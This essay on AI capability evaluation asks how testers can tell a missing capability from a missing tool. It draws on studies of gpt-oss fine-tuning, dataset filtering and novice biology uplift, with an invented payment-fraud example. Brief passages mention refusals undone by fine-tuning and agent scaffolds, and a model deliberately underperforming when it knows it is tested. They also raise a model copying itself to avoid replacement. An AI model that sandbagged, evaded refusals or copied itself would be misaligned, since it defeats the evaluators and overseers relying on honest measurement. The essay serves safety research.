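Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when the 23 becomes a 24, and still answer 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever he asks. The answer is still correct, but it will also be 57 when he changes 23 to 24. Or suppose he tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to answer 57. If he then replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", the number will probably change, although the sum hasn't. In both cases some other task explains the output better than addition does. The evaluator can check this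 in the first case by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number and seeing whether the model outputs that number instead.

Harding and Sharadin build this test into a protocol:

1. Choose an operationalisation of the task and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. In each set, turn every query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Discard the outputs that aren't directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance.
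5. See how often the model succeeds on the remaining queries. If it succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

The fourth step can change the meaning of a score. Suppose that in the trials with an e-mail account, A attempted 90 of its 100 requests and B attempted 95. Then A's 80 successes are 89% of its attempts and B's two are about 2%, so the comparison hardly changes. But B could have reached the same score by declining 97 requests and succeeding in two of the three it attempted. B might then be a competent model that seldom tries. Three attempts are too few to tell, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

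The test has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. For some tasks, such as translation, it may be hard to find a change to the input that doesn't matter to the task. Two capabilities may also produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and then no behavioural test can separate them. A model that samples its words will rarely write the same fraudulent e-mail twice, even from the same input, so "the same output" would have to mean something looser, such as a message that asks for the same payment to the same account. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition and expect that researchers will sometimes need to look inside the model.

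### What the name of a model refers to

The definition also requires us to say what M is. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its *core function*, which takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the software that splits text into tokens, the procedure that uses the scores to choose a token, any hidden instructions, the content filters and the tools.

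If only the core function counts as the model, no language model can write a sentence unaided, because that function only returns scores. This makes it awkward to say that A lacks a capability just because it needs something outside itself. If A couldn't send e-mail because it needs an e-mail account, then it also couldn't write, because it needs a sampling procedure. An opponent could reply that a chat model always runs with a sampling procedure but not always with an e-mail account.

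That reply is close to Harding and Sharadin's own *fixed point* perspective. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. They leave sampling out of the model because evaluators vary it. They also describe the choice as largely a matter of convention, to be judged by how useful it is for evaluating models.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also adopts the convention, separating a system's *identity conditions* from its *operational context*. The identity conditions include the architecture, parameters, version and any fine-tuning, which is further training for some purpose. The operational context includes tools, settings such as the sampling temperature, and limits on output length. An evaluator using this framework would record A's e-mail account as a condition of the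 test.

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that there be *some* set of background conditions in which the model succeeds when it tries. A succeeds when it has an e-mail account, so it has the capability for payment fraud even while it runs in the chat window, where it fails. B, as far as anyone has tested it, does not have the capability. The view that abilities outlast their means gave the same verdict, but here the verdict depends on what "A" refers to. If A came with a built-in e-mail program and every evaluator tested it that way, the fixed point perspective would count the program as part of the model. Removing the program would then leave a different model with the same weights.

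As an exception, Harding and Sharadin think it is appropriate to treat an especially complex scaffold as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. A scaffold is the software that surrounds a model, and a complex one might chain together many calls to the model. They present this exception as a consequence of the fixed point perspective, but it doesn't seem to follow, because a scaffold's complexity doesn't determine whether it is fixed. An evaluator could test one model in three different complex scaffolds, or test another with the same one-line instruction every time. Harding and Sharadin also don't say how complex a scaffold has to be to create a new model.

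A with an e-mail account is still the same model, because the account is so simple. But suppose A succeeded only inside a program that looked up suppliers, planned the fraud, called A fifty times and checked each reply. By this exception, the capability would belong to the new model, consisting of A and the program, and not to A in its chat window.

### A perfect filter and a missing account

People who deploy a model often want to know what it can do in one product. Harding and Sharadin's protocol can test for these *deployment-specific* capabilities if the evaluator holds more background conditions fixed. In a web application, for example, users can usually change only the prompt. The evaluator should also use only queries the model could meet in that product. A model may then have a deployment-specific capability without the general one, which Harding and Sharadin call "generic". If an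 auctioneer handles only vases that Kevin has memorised, Kevin can detect forgeries in that job and nowhere else.

In the opposite case, Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that stops every output of a certain harmful kind, though real filters let some through. They conclude that the model keeps its general capability to produce such outputs but lacks the deployment-specific capability, because the filter masks the general one. The system of model and filter together seems to lack the capability altogether.

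The verdicts are the same when the e-mail account is missing. A keeps its general capability for payment fraud, since it succeeds in other conditions. It lacks the deployment-specific capability, since nothing a user types in the chat window will cause A to send an e-mail. The chat product as a whole can't commit the fraud.

But the two cases work differently. The model behind the filter still generates the harmful text, which the filter keeps from the user. A model without an e-mail account may generate the same text as before, but nothing is set up to send it. Harding and Sharadin make the difference clearer when they suggest that an act is *practically available* to a model that produces only text to the extent that the model is likely to produce a string of text that would count as performing it. If no string would count, the act isn't available at all.

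Suppose A's e-mail program sends a message whenever A writes a certain command followed by an address and some text. A writes a suitable command with probability 0.3 when given a fraudster's instructions. If the company removes the program but leaves the instructions in place, A's core function will return the same scores and A will write the same command with the same probability. But the command is now only text on a user's screen, so the availability of sending an e-mail has fallen from 0.3 to zero even though nothing in A has changed.

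With a perfect filter, by contrast, the model is as likely as ever to write a fraudulent message, and what it writes still counts as one even though the filter deletes it. So "masked" fits the filtered capability but not a capability whose tool is missing, just as it didn't fit the serve of a player without a racquet. A's general capability survives both changes because availability depends on the background conditions, and the definition requires only one suitable set of them.

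### When the tool does the work

If the background conditions may include any tool, they may include one that does the whole task, and the triviality problem returns. Harding and Sharadin discuss a simple version in which the prompt contains the answer and the model repeats it. They reply that this output is directed at repeating the answer, so the evaluator should discard it.

This handles the test in which B received a complete set of fraudulent messages and completed 70 of 100 requests. Suppose the testers ask for a fraud involving a different supplier but don't change the prepared messages. If B sends them unchanged, with the wrong supplier's name, its output isn't directed at the fraud the testers requested. A, which writes its own messages, would use the new name.

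A tool that reacts to the query is harder to detect. Suppose a scaffold contains a calculator that reads the user's question, works out the sum and puts it in the model's prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. When the user asks for 23 + 34, the model answers 57. When the user changes 23 to 24, the calculator supplies 58 and the model repeats it. Rewording the question doesn't change the answer. The output passes both halves of the behavioural test, although the calculator, not the model, did the addition.

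An evaluator can expose this by changing the question in the model's prompt while leaving the calculator's result at 57. The model will still answer 57. So the evaluator must change what enters the core function, which may not be what the user typed. Harding and Sharadin note that companies often hide much of a product's scaffolding from users, so an outside evaluator may be unable to make the right change.

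The test can't catch one version of this case, even in principle. Suppose the model reads the question itself, sends 23 and 34 to the calculator and reports the result. Everything it writes is now directed at finding the sum. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, it has the capability to add, because it succeeds when it tries in conditions that include a calculator. Yet almost any model that can copy two numbers would succeed too. A also uses its e-mail account on purpose, so checking whether the model tries can't tell us why the account merely lets A act while the calculator does the task for the model. To explain that, we need the comparison suggested in the previous section, in which we give different models the same tool and measure how much of the difference between them remains.

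An experiment in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Strong models wrote *harnesses*, or scaffolds, to help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, on four tests of reasoning about what people believe and want. The strong models could see only 5% of the questions while they worked, and the weaker model's weights stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a harness and 91% with the best one.

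All 57 harnesses written for GPT-5.4-mini forced its answers into a format that a program could read, which plausibly let the model show competence it already had. But 31 of them also contained a *deterministic solver*, code that works out answers by rule. On one of the four tests, BigToM, many questions depend on whether a character saw something change, and a few rules are enough to answer them. Harnesses written by GPT-5.5 scored 100% there, while GPT-5.4-mini alone had scored 50% on questions with two possible answers, no better than guessing. It would be odd to credit GPT-5.4-mini with that success when the code supplied so much of the reasoning.

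Five of the strong models also wrote harnesses for a better model, Gemini-3.5-flash.

| | Without a harness | With a harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.262 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 0.761 | 0.871 | 0.110 |
| Gap between them | 0.273 | 0.121 | |

*Average accuracy over four tests, from Qian and colleagues. The bottom row is a subtraction.*

The gap shrank by more than half, which suggests that much of the difference between the two models lay in work that the harnesses took over. The comparison is imperfect because the strong models wrote separate harnesses for each weaker model, and Gemini-3.5-flash had less room to improve.

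Qian and colleagues describe their result as transferring capability through the harness instead of the weights. Harding and Sharadin would probably say that the more elaborate harnesses create new models, so the 91% score would belong to the combination of model and harness. This is sensible for the solvers but less so for the formatting, which may only have removed an obstacle. The single score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

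### When the model never tries

Companies often train models to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's outputs and the developer uses their preferences to adjust the weights. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly leaves capabilities intact and changes how often the model tries to use them. It adjusts the model only slightly compared with its earlier training, a little further training can undo it, and clever prompts can get around it. So a model that refuses to write hate speech usually still has the capability, but a lower *propensity*, or tendency, to exercise it.

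Suppose that the refusal training worked perfectly and the model never tried to write hate speech, whatever anyone typed. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the capability. But it might still be true that *if* the model tried, it would succeed. The same difficulty arises for Lehrer's man with the aversion to red sugar balls. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether this conditional is definitely true or false of such a model, because their notion of trying is so minimal.

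Their protocol gives no result either, because the evaluator discards every output in the fourth step and is left with no successes out of no attempts. If he counted a model that never tries as one that succeeds whenever it tries, a chess program would also have the capability to write hate speech. If he instead requires a minimum number of attempts, both the chess program and the perfectly trained model lack the capability. That may be the right answer about both, but it leaves out the possibility that one of them contains almost everything needed for the task.

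Harding and Sharadin suggest adopting Mandelkern and colleagues' amendment, which requires that some practically available action would lead to success. Each string that counts as hate speech is now very unlikely to appear, so none is practically available and, by this standard, the model lacks the capability.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over to all conditions in which the model is used. Removing a tool leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't take away a general capability in the same way.

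| | What it changes | General capability | Deployment-specific capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect content filter | The surroundings | Kept | Absent |
| No e-mail account | The surroundings | Kept | Absent |
| Perfect refusal training | The weights | Absent, given the amendment | Absent |

Strictly speaking, the last row compares two models. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning always produces a new model, because it doesn't differ in kind from training another model from the old one's weights. On their view, the original model keeps its capability and the fine-tuned model never had it.

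The same rule limits what an evaluator can learn by fine-tuning. If he trains the refusing model further and it then writes hate speech, he has directly shown only that the resulting model can do so. Harding and Sharadin count this as indirect evidence about the original model, provided the extra training used very little computing power compared with the original training. Brief training is more likely to have brought out an existing ability than to have created a new one. They also suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

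Oddly, under this rule, a few minutes of fine-tuning that barely alters the weights produces a new model, but a calculator that takes over all of a model's arithmetic leaves the model the same. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they regard the boundary as a convention. But a convention about names doesn't determine whether the calculator or the fine-tuning made more difference to the result.

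### Success as a function of the situation

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, don't treat a capability as something a system simply has or lacks. They regard it as a disposition that comes in degrees, and they measure it by how the probability of a behaviour varies with the situation:

*p(v | π, θ)*

Here *v* is the behaviour, *π* the relevant features of the situation, and *θ* the properties of the system that affect the outcome. To measure a capability, researchers keep the system the same, vary *π*, and record how often *v* occurs. For arithmetic, *π* might include the length of the numbers and the number of steps in the calculation. Researchers can summarise the resulting curve by, for example, the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

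Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities by the features that reveal them. Features that make a task harder, such as longer numbers, reveal a capability, while features that give the system more or less reason to act, such as a user's justification for a harmful request, reveal a propensity. They add that *π* may have other dimensions, such as the availability of tools.

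Let *v* be the completion of a fraudulent payment request, and let *π* consist of whether the model has an e-mail account and how many questions the firm's employee asks before he pays, which was one in the original trials.

| | No account | Account, no questions | Account, one question | Account, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| Model B | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

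*Probability of success. Invented figures.*

On this view, a capability is the whole pattern of results, so A and B differ even though both score zero without an e-mail account. With one, A usually succeeds against an employee who asks one question, while B usually fails even against an employee who asks none.

The table also contains more information than Harding and Sharadin's definition requires. To compare models fairly, they recommend finding the background conditions in which each does best. For A, that might mean reporting 95%, which leaves out how badly it does when the employee asks three questions. But Voudouris and colleagues can't draw the table without a theory of which features of a situation matter, and they admit that nobody has one yet for most AI capabilities.

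More questions from the employee make the fraud harder, by an amount that depends on the model. But the account is a minimal precondition, so without it the probability of success is zero whatever the model's *θ*, and the first column can't be used to compare A and B.

It is less clear that Voudouris and colleagues would put the e-mail account in *π*. They list tool availability among the features of a situation, but they also say that a model with access to tools has different capabilities from the same model in isolation, and that a filter changes the subject of the measurement. On that view, the chat product and A with an e-mail account are two systems, each with its own *θ*, and the chat product has a capability of zero. In a single measurement, the account can't be part of both the situation and the system. They say that no choice of subject is universally correct, but researchers should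 state which one they have chosen.

Their comparison with a fragile glass gives some reason to treat the e-mail account as part of the situation. They point out that a glass in a protective box is still fragile, and they warn against measuring the glass and the box together. The box corresponds to a filter. An e-mail account is more like the hammer that strikes the glass, and we don't usually say that the fragility belongs to the glass and the hammer together.

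A calculator shows why the same choice doesn't suit every tool. Suppose A multiplies long numbers correctly 60% of the time and B 10% of the time, but both succeed 99% of the time with a calculator. If we put the calculator in *π*, we can still record all four figures. Supplying the e-mail account makes two identical scores very different, whereas supplying the calculator makes two different scores the same. So an evaluator who wants to know what A itself contributes should supply the account and withhold the calculator. An evaluator who wants to know how a product with a calculator will perform should test the model and calculator as one system.

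## How tests can tell an absent capability from one that lacks its means

A tester has one model in a chat window and doesn't know whether it performs like A or like B. He makes a hundred fraudulent payment requests, and the model completes none of them. He still doesn't know which kind he has, because neither kind could complete a request without an e-mail account.

The *likelihood ratio* makes this exact. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio determines how far the result should change the odds between the two hypotheses:

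*odds after the trial = odds before the trial × likelihood ratio*

| Result of one trial | Probability if the model is like A | Probability if it is like B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure without an account | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Failure with an account | 20% | 98% | 0.20 |
| Success with an account | 80% | 2% | 40 |

*Based on the invented success rates of 80% and 2%.*

If the tester starts with even odds that the model is like A or like B, a million failures in the chat window don't change those odds. Three failures with an account make the odds about 118 to 1 that the model is like B. If the tester instead saw a single success with an account, the odds would be 40 to 1 that the model is like A.

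The ratio in the top row is exactly 1 because an account is a minimal precondition. A calculator is not a minimal precondition for multiplication. With the earlier success rates of 60% for A and 10% for B, a failure without a calculator has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so it is evidence against the model being like A.

If the tester reads what the model wrote and finds a convincing draft of the fraudulent message, he also has evidence that the model can do that part of the task. If the model completed a request from the chat window, he would learn that he was wrong about what the model needed.

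### Describing the tool instead of supplying it

A tester who can't give a model an e-mail account may instead tell it that it has one and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers to such questions are weak evidence about how the same model will behave inside a scaffold. They discuss propensities and explicitly set capability tests aside, but most of their reasons apply to capabilities too.

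They list four differences between a bare model and a model in a scaffold. First, a questionnaire states the important facts in a few sentences, while a scaffolded model has to find them in a stream of material. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that the company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would copy itself. The scaffolded model sees a workspace with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an e-mail about tomorrow's update to a new version, and has to work out that the update means its own replacement. Second, the bare model usually picks from a few prepared answers, while the scaffolded one has to build up an action from many small steps. Third, the scaffolded model gets feedback from its surroundings as it acts. Fourth, its scaffold may prompt it to plan or give it a memory.

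Some of the evidence is about success at tasks. A model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of questions about time correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9%. In another experiment, a scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. On some machine learning problems, 13.6% of o1-preview's solutions beat the median human, and a different scaffold raised that share to 59.1%. A model that scores low on its own can therefore score high in a scaffold.

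Refusals may not carry over either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests as agents, even without a trick to get around their training. They describe the evidence as preliminary. A bare model's answers still have some value, since an e-mail account is unlikely to help a model that can't explain how invoices work when asked directly. But a tester who wants to know what A would do with an account should give it one, in a simulated firm if necessary.

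### No successes in a hundred trials

Now take a third model, C, which has an account and completes none of 100 requests. If C's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03*

If C succeeded more than about 3% of the time, a run of 100 failures would happen less than once in twenty such tests. That 3% is the 95% *upper bound* on C's success rate. For larger numbers of trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so a tester who wanted a bound of 0.1% would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

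The result clearly distinguishes C from A, but not from B, because a model with B's 2% success rate would fail all 100 trials about 13% of the time. A rate below 3% can still matter. If C succeeded 1% of the time and received 10,000 requests, it would complete about 100 frauds.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. C may have failed because it lacks the capability, because the testers didn't elicit its best performance, or because it didn't try. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested and had a reason to do badly.

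More trials of the same kind won't separate these explanations. Suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that their set-up has a fault that would make even a model like A fail every time, such as a confusing instruction. If C is like A, the probability of 100 failures is then

*0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1*

If C has no capability at all, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.1, and would still be about 0.1 after a million trials. After the first few failures, the testers learn more by checking the set-up than by repeating the test.

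One check is to run A through the test. If A completes about 80 requests, the account and the instructions work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose the same kind of check for tests of propensities, using systems that researchers have trained to have the trait. If a test misses the trait in those systems, its failure to find the trait in other systems isn't good evidence that they lack it.

But A's success doesn't show that C was trying, so the testers also have to read C's transcripts. If C declined 97 requests and failed at the other three, only three trials tested its competence, and the upper bound on its success rate when it tries rises from 3% to 63%. The test conditions matter too, since C may have reached a token limit halfway through a correspondence it was handling well.

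### Supplying tools and further training

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 when it prepared to release gpt-oss, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Users could add tools or train away refusals, so testing only the released version would have missed much of what the model could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do what a skilled attacker could do with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests and for succeeding at biology and cybersecurity tasks. They gave it a web browser for both kinds of task, and a terminal for cybersecurity.

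One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so its score didn't show whether it could. After the training, it scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to the browser.

This doesn't prove that the whole capability was there beforehand. The training also included biology questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, so the model may have learned some of what it later showed. Success after any fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about the original model. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even with a browser and training aimed at that weakness, so a missing tool or a refusal is a poor explanation of that result.

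The cybersecurity results were different. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained solutions, so the model could use the browser for research but not to look up the answers. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also made little difference. The trained model didn't try to use it 74% of the time and got useful information from it only 4% of the time. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that required the model to chain several steps together, every version scored 0% unless given hints, and so did o3, a stronger OpenAI model.

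This zero is much better evidence of an absent capability than the zero in biology, because the model had its tools, tried the tasks and had further training. But there were only five exercises, and even if they were a random sample of similar ones, failing all five would be compatible with being able to solve up to 45% of such exercises.

Many of the failures also came from using time poorly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues describe these as failures of general ability rather than of cybersecurity knowledge. They add that their scaffolds were simple, and that scaffolds which divide the work among several agents have improved results elsewhere. A better scaffold might have helped the model avoid these failures. The comparison between different models was meant to show whether such a scaffold would have supplied a missing means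 or done part of the task itself.

Their estimate of what an attacker could gain by retrying also bears on the upper bound. They calculated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

*1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

where *p* is the success rate of one attempt and *α* allows for the fact that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. With *α* = 1 the attempts are independent. With *α* = 0.5, an invented value, 100 attempts count for only 10, and 100 failures in a row would give an upper bound of about 26% instead of 3%. For the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them.

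OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level of capability in either field. OpenAI was judging its own model before a release it wanted to make, but the tests were at least designed to give a dangerous capability a fair chance to appear.

### Supplying knowledge

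Knowledge is harder to classify than a browser, because a model can hold it in its weights or read it in a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge out of the weights and then supplied it in the prompt. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from the full set of documents, and for the others they filtered out documents whose vocabulary suggested dangerous biology, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

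O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is fairly harmless but closely related to what a bioweapon would require. High scores on this test can be misleading, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general subjects hardly changed.

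A low score could still mean that the models had the knowledge and something was suppressing it. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied *circuit breaking*, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when certain topics come up, to the unfiltered model. This model also scored badly. They then trained all the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text that contained no dangerous biology. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its score, but the filtered models didn't improve.

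This is close to an ideal test because the Wikipedia text could undo the scrambling but couldn't have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken model must already have had the knowledge. The filtered models had no such knowledge to recover. Training them instead on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers improved their results, though they still did worse than the unfiltered model. They may have improved simply by learning from the papers.

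In the last experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract.

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford news item that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. Answering from memory is a different act from answering from a supplied passage, so the result with the abstracts only seems to contradict him. The filtered models couldn't answer the questions from memory, and nothing in the experiments suggests that this capability was hidden. They could answer when given a passage that contained the answer, and presumably could have done so from the start.

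But the abstract supplied most of what the models needed, because O'Brien and colleagues had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with it to hand. A filtered model that answers one has shown that it can read, much as someone who repeats what a Finn dictates through an earpiece has shown that she can repeat sounds. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, compares the experiment to a search tool that always finds the right passage. A real attacker would also need to find the passage, judge whether it was reliable and combine it with others. The experiment didn't test whether the filtered models could help with those tasks, and it used only small models and multiple-choice questions.

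### Physical skill in the laboratory

A chat model can explain how to grow cells, but a person has to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with a model's help. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models were the leading ones of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, but nobody taught them how to use any of it.

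| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

*Results from Hong and colleagues. Growing cells was one of the three core tasks.*

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

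The main result is weak evidence that the models were no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, and so a 64% chance of finding no effect. If the models had no effect, that chance would have been about 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, which hardly changes the odds that the models helped. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with models. A test that records only whether someone finished can miss a capability that covers most of the task.

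Even a conclusive failure by novices using models wouldn't have shown which of the two was lacking. Physical skill was probably part of the trouble. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a dish of cells. But more than half the novices managed to grow cells without a language model, though the researchers had expected this to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill. The models also made errors, often recommending the wrong sequences and materials for assembling pieces of DNA. Some participants may have got less from the models than they could have, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture.

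To find out what the model itself contributed, an experimenter could have trained technicians follow its instructions exactly and compare the results with those from a weaker model's instructions. The technicians would have to carry out the mistakes as well. If they quietly corrected a wrong reagent, they would be supplying knowledge as well as skill, and the model would get credit for that knowledge. Hong and colleagues instead asked what a novice can do with a model, so the novices' lack of skill belongs in their test. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more practised users might do better.

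### Harmless tasks of the same kind

Sometimes it would be wrong to supply the missing means. A tester can't let a model defraud a real firm or help a biologist make a real weapon. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing the model on harmless tasks with the same structure as the dangerous one, varying their difficulty, and extrapolating from the results. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it apart.

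For model C, the testers might choose an honest task that also requires persuading an employee by e-mail, such as getting a firm to correct a real mistake in its records. They could vary how many questions the employee asks before he agrees. If C usually succeeded even when the employee asked three questions, its failure to complete any of the 100 fraudulent requests would start to look like reluctance. A harmless task gives the model no reason to refuse, so it separates competence from willingness, which the original test couldn't do.

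The method depends on the two tasks requiring the same things, and Voudouris and colleagues call finding such tasks the main scientific challenge. Fraud requires a false story that holds together under questioning, and an honest correction does not, so C could be good at honest corrections but hopeless at fraud.

The experiments on gpt-oss, on filtered models and on novices all relied on some extrapolation of this kind, since their tasks mostly stood in for more dangerous ones. Such extrapolation can fail, as the filtered models show. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, including school and college biology, but had almost no knowledge of the topics that O'Brien and colleagues had removed. A tester who extrapolated from the ordinary biology questions would have wrongly concluded that the filtered models had dangerous knowledge. To notice the gap, the tester would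 have had to ask about something much closer to the dangerous material.

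## What a missing tool proves about safety

Suppose the company knows from testing that model A can commit payment fraud when it has an e-mail account, and still wants to release A in a chat window. Its safety team might argue that the chat product can't commit this fraud because it has no e-mail account. Whether this argument holds depends on what "can't" means. People who assess AI systems have developed their own vocabulary for this.

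### Three kinds of capability

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). In it, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues call the resources and opportunities that a system has for affecting the world its available *affordances*. An e-mail account is an affordance, and so is access to the internet. They then distinguish three kinds of capability:

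- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could eventually obtain from its current situation.

A trained chatbot in storage, with nobody running it, has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual capability. The three kinds of capability differ as follows for A and payment fraud by e-mail.

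| A's surroundings | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | No | Only if A can get someone to give it an account | Yes |
| Chat window and a browser in which A can open an account | No | Yes | Yes |
| E-mail account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A contextual capability is close to a specific ability, and an absolute capability is close to a general one. But the definition of an absolute capability doesn't limit what we may imagine adding, which raises the triviality problem. Sharkey and colleagues count six-digit addition among GPT-4's reachable capabilities because, though it may be unable to add two six-digit numbers itself, it could find a calculator on the web if it had a browser. By their definition, six-digit addition must also be an absolute capability of almost any language model, since a calculator is a possible affordance.

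They also hold that new affordances leave a system's absolute capabilities unchanged, while new instructions can change them. They count the weights, the standing instructions and any database the system consults as parts of the system. So if a developer puts the manual for a hacking program into the instructions, the system may gain an absolute capability. In practice, a tool usually comes with instructions for using it. When the company connects A to an e-mail program, it also adds text that explains the program's commands. Strictly, that text makes A a different system, and a tester who measured the earlier one may have missed a capability that the text added.

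The notion of a reachable capability captures a difference that the philosophers' distinction between general and specific abilities leaves out. A tennis player whose racquet is in her car and a player on an island without racquets both have the general ability to serve and lack the specific ability, but only the first can gain it within five minutes. This difference matters more than what they have in common for predicting what someone will do this afternoon.

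The definition covers only affordances the system itself could obtain, including by persuading somebody. If an engineer gives A an account on her own initiative, A didn't reach it, but a safety team has to consider that possibility too.

### Where the missing means can come from

Developers often supply the missing tools, since tools make a product more useful. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any change in a system's affordances. They also want developers to release systems in stages, first to trusted researchers and then to the public.

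Users can also connect tools. Suppose the company sells access to A to 100 firms, and each firm has a 2% chance of connecting it to e-mail within a year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does is

*1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

So the company could be right that A will probably have no account at any given firm, but wrong to conclude that A will have no account anywhere.

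A user may also do the missing part himself. A fraudster with his own e-mail account can copy A's message out of the chat window and send it. The firm loses its money even though A has sent nothing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares the route to a harmful outcome to a ladder. People already have some of the rungs, such as money, materials, access or training, and an AI model may add others. In one of Musheno's examples, from ordinary research, scientists used language models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. The models had no laboratory, so the scientists made and tested nearly 300 of the designs in their own, and 16 worked.

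Lacking a tool therefore limits what a model can do alone much more than it limits what a person who has the tool can do with the model's help.

If someone releases or steals A's weights, whoever runs them decides which tools A gets. Sharkey and colleagues point out that very capable systems are more attractive to thieves and would also be better at copying themselves to other computers. The systems with the greatest absolute capabilities may therefore be the most likely to gain affordances that nobody meant them to have.

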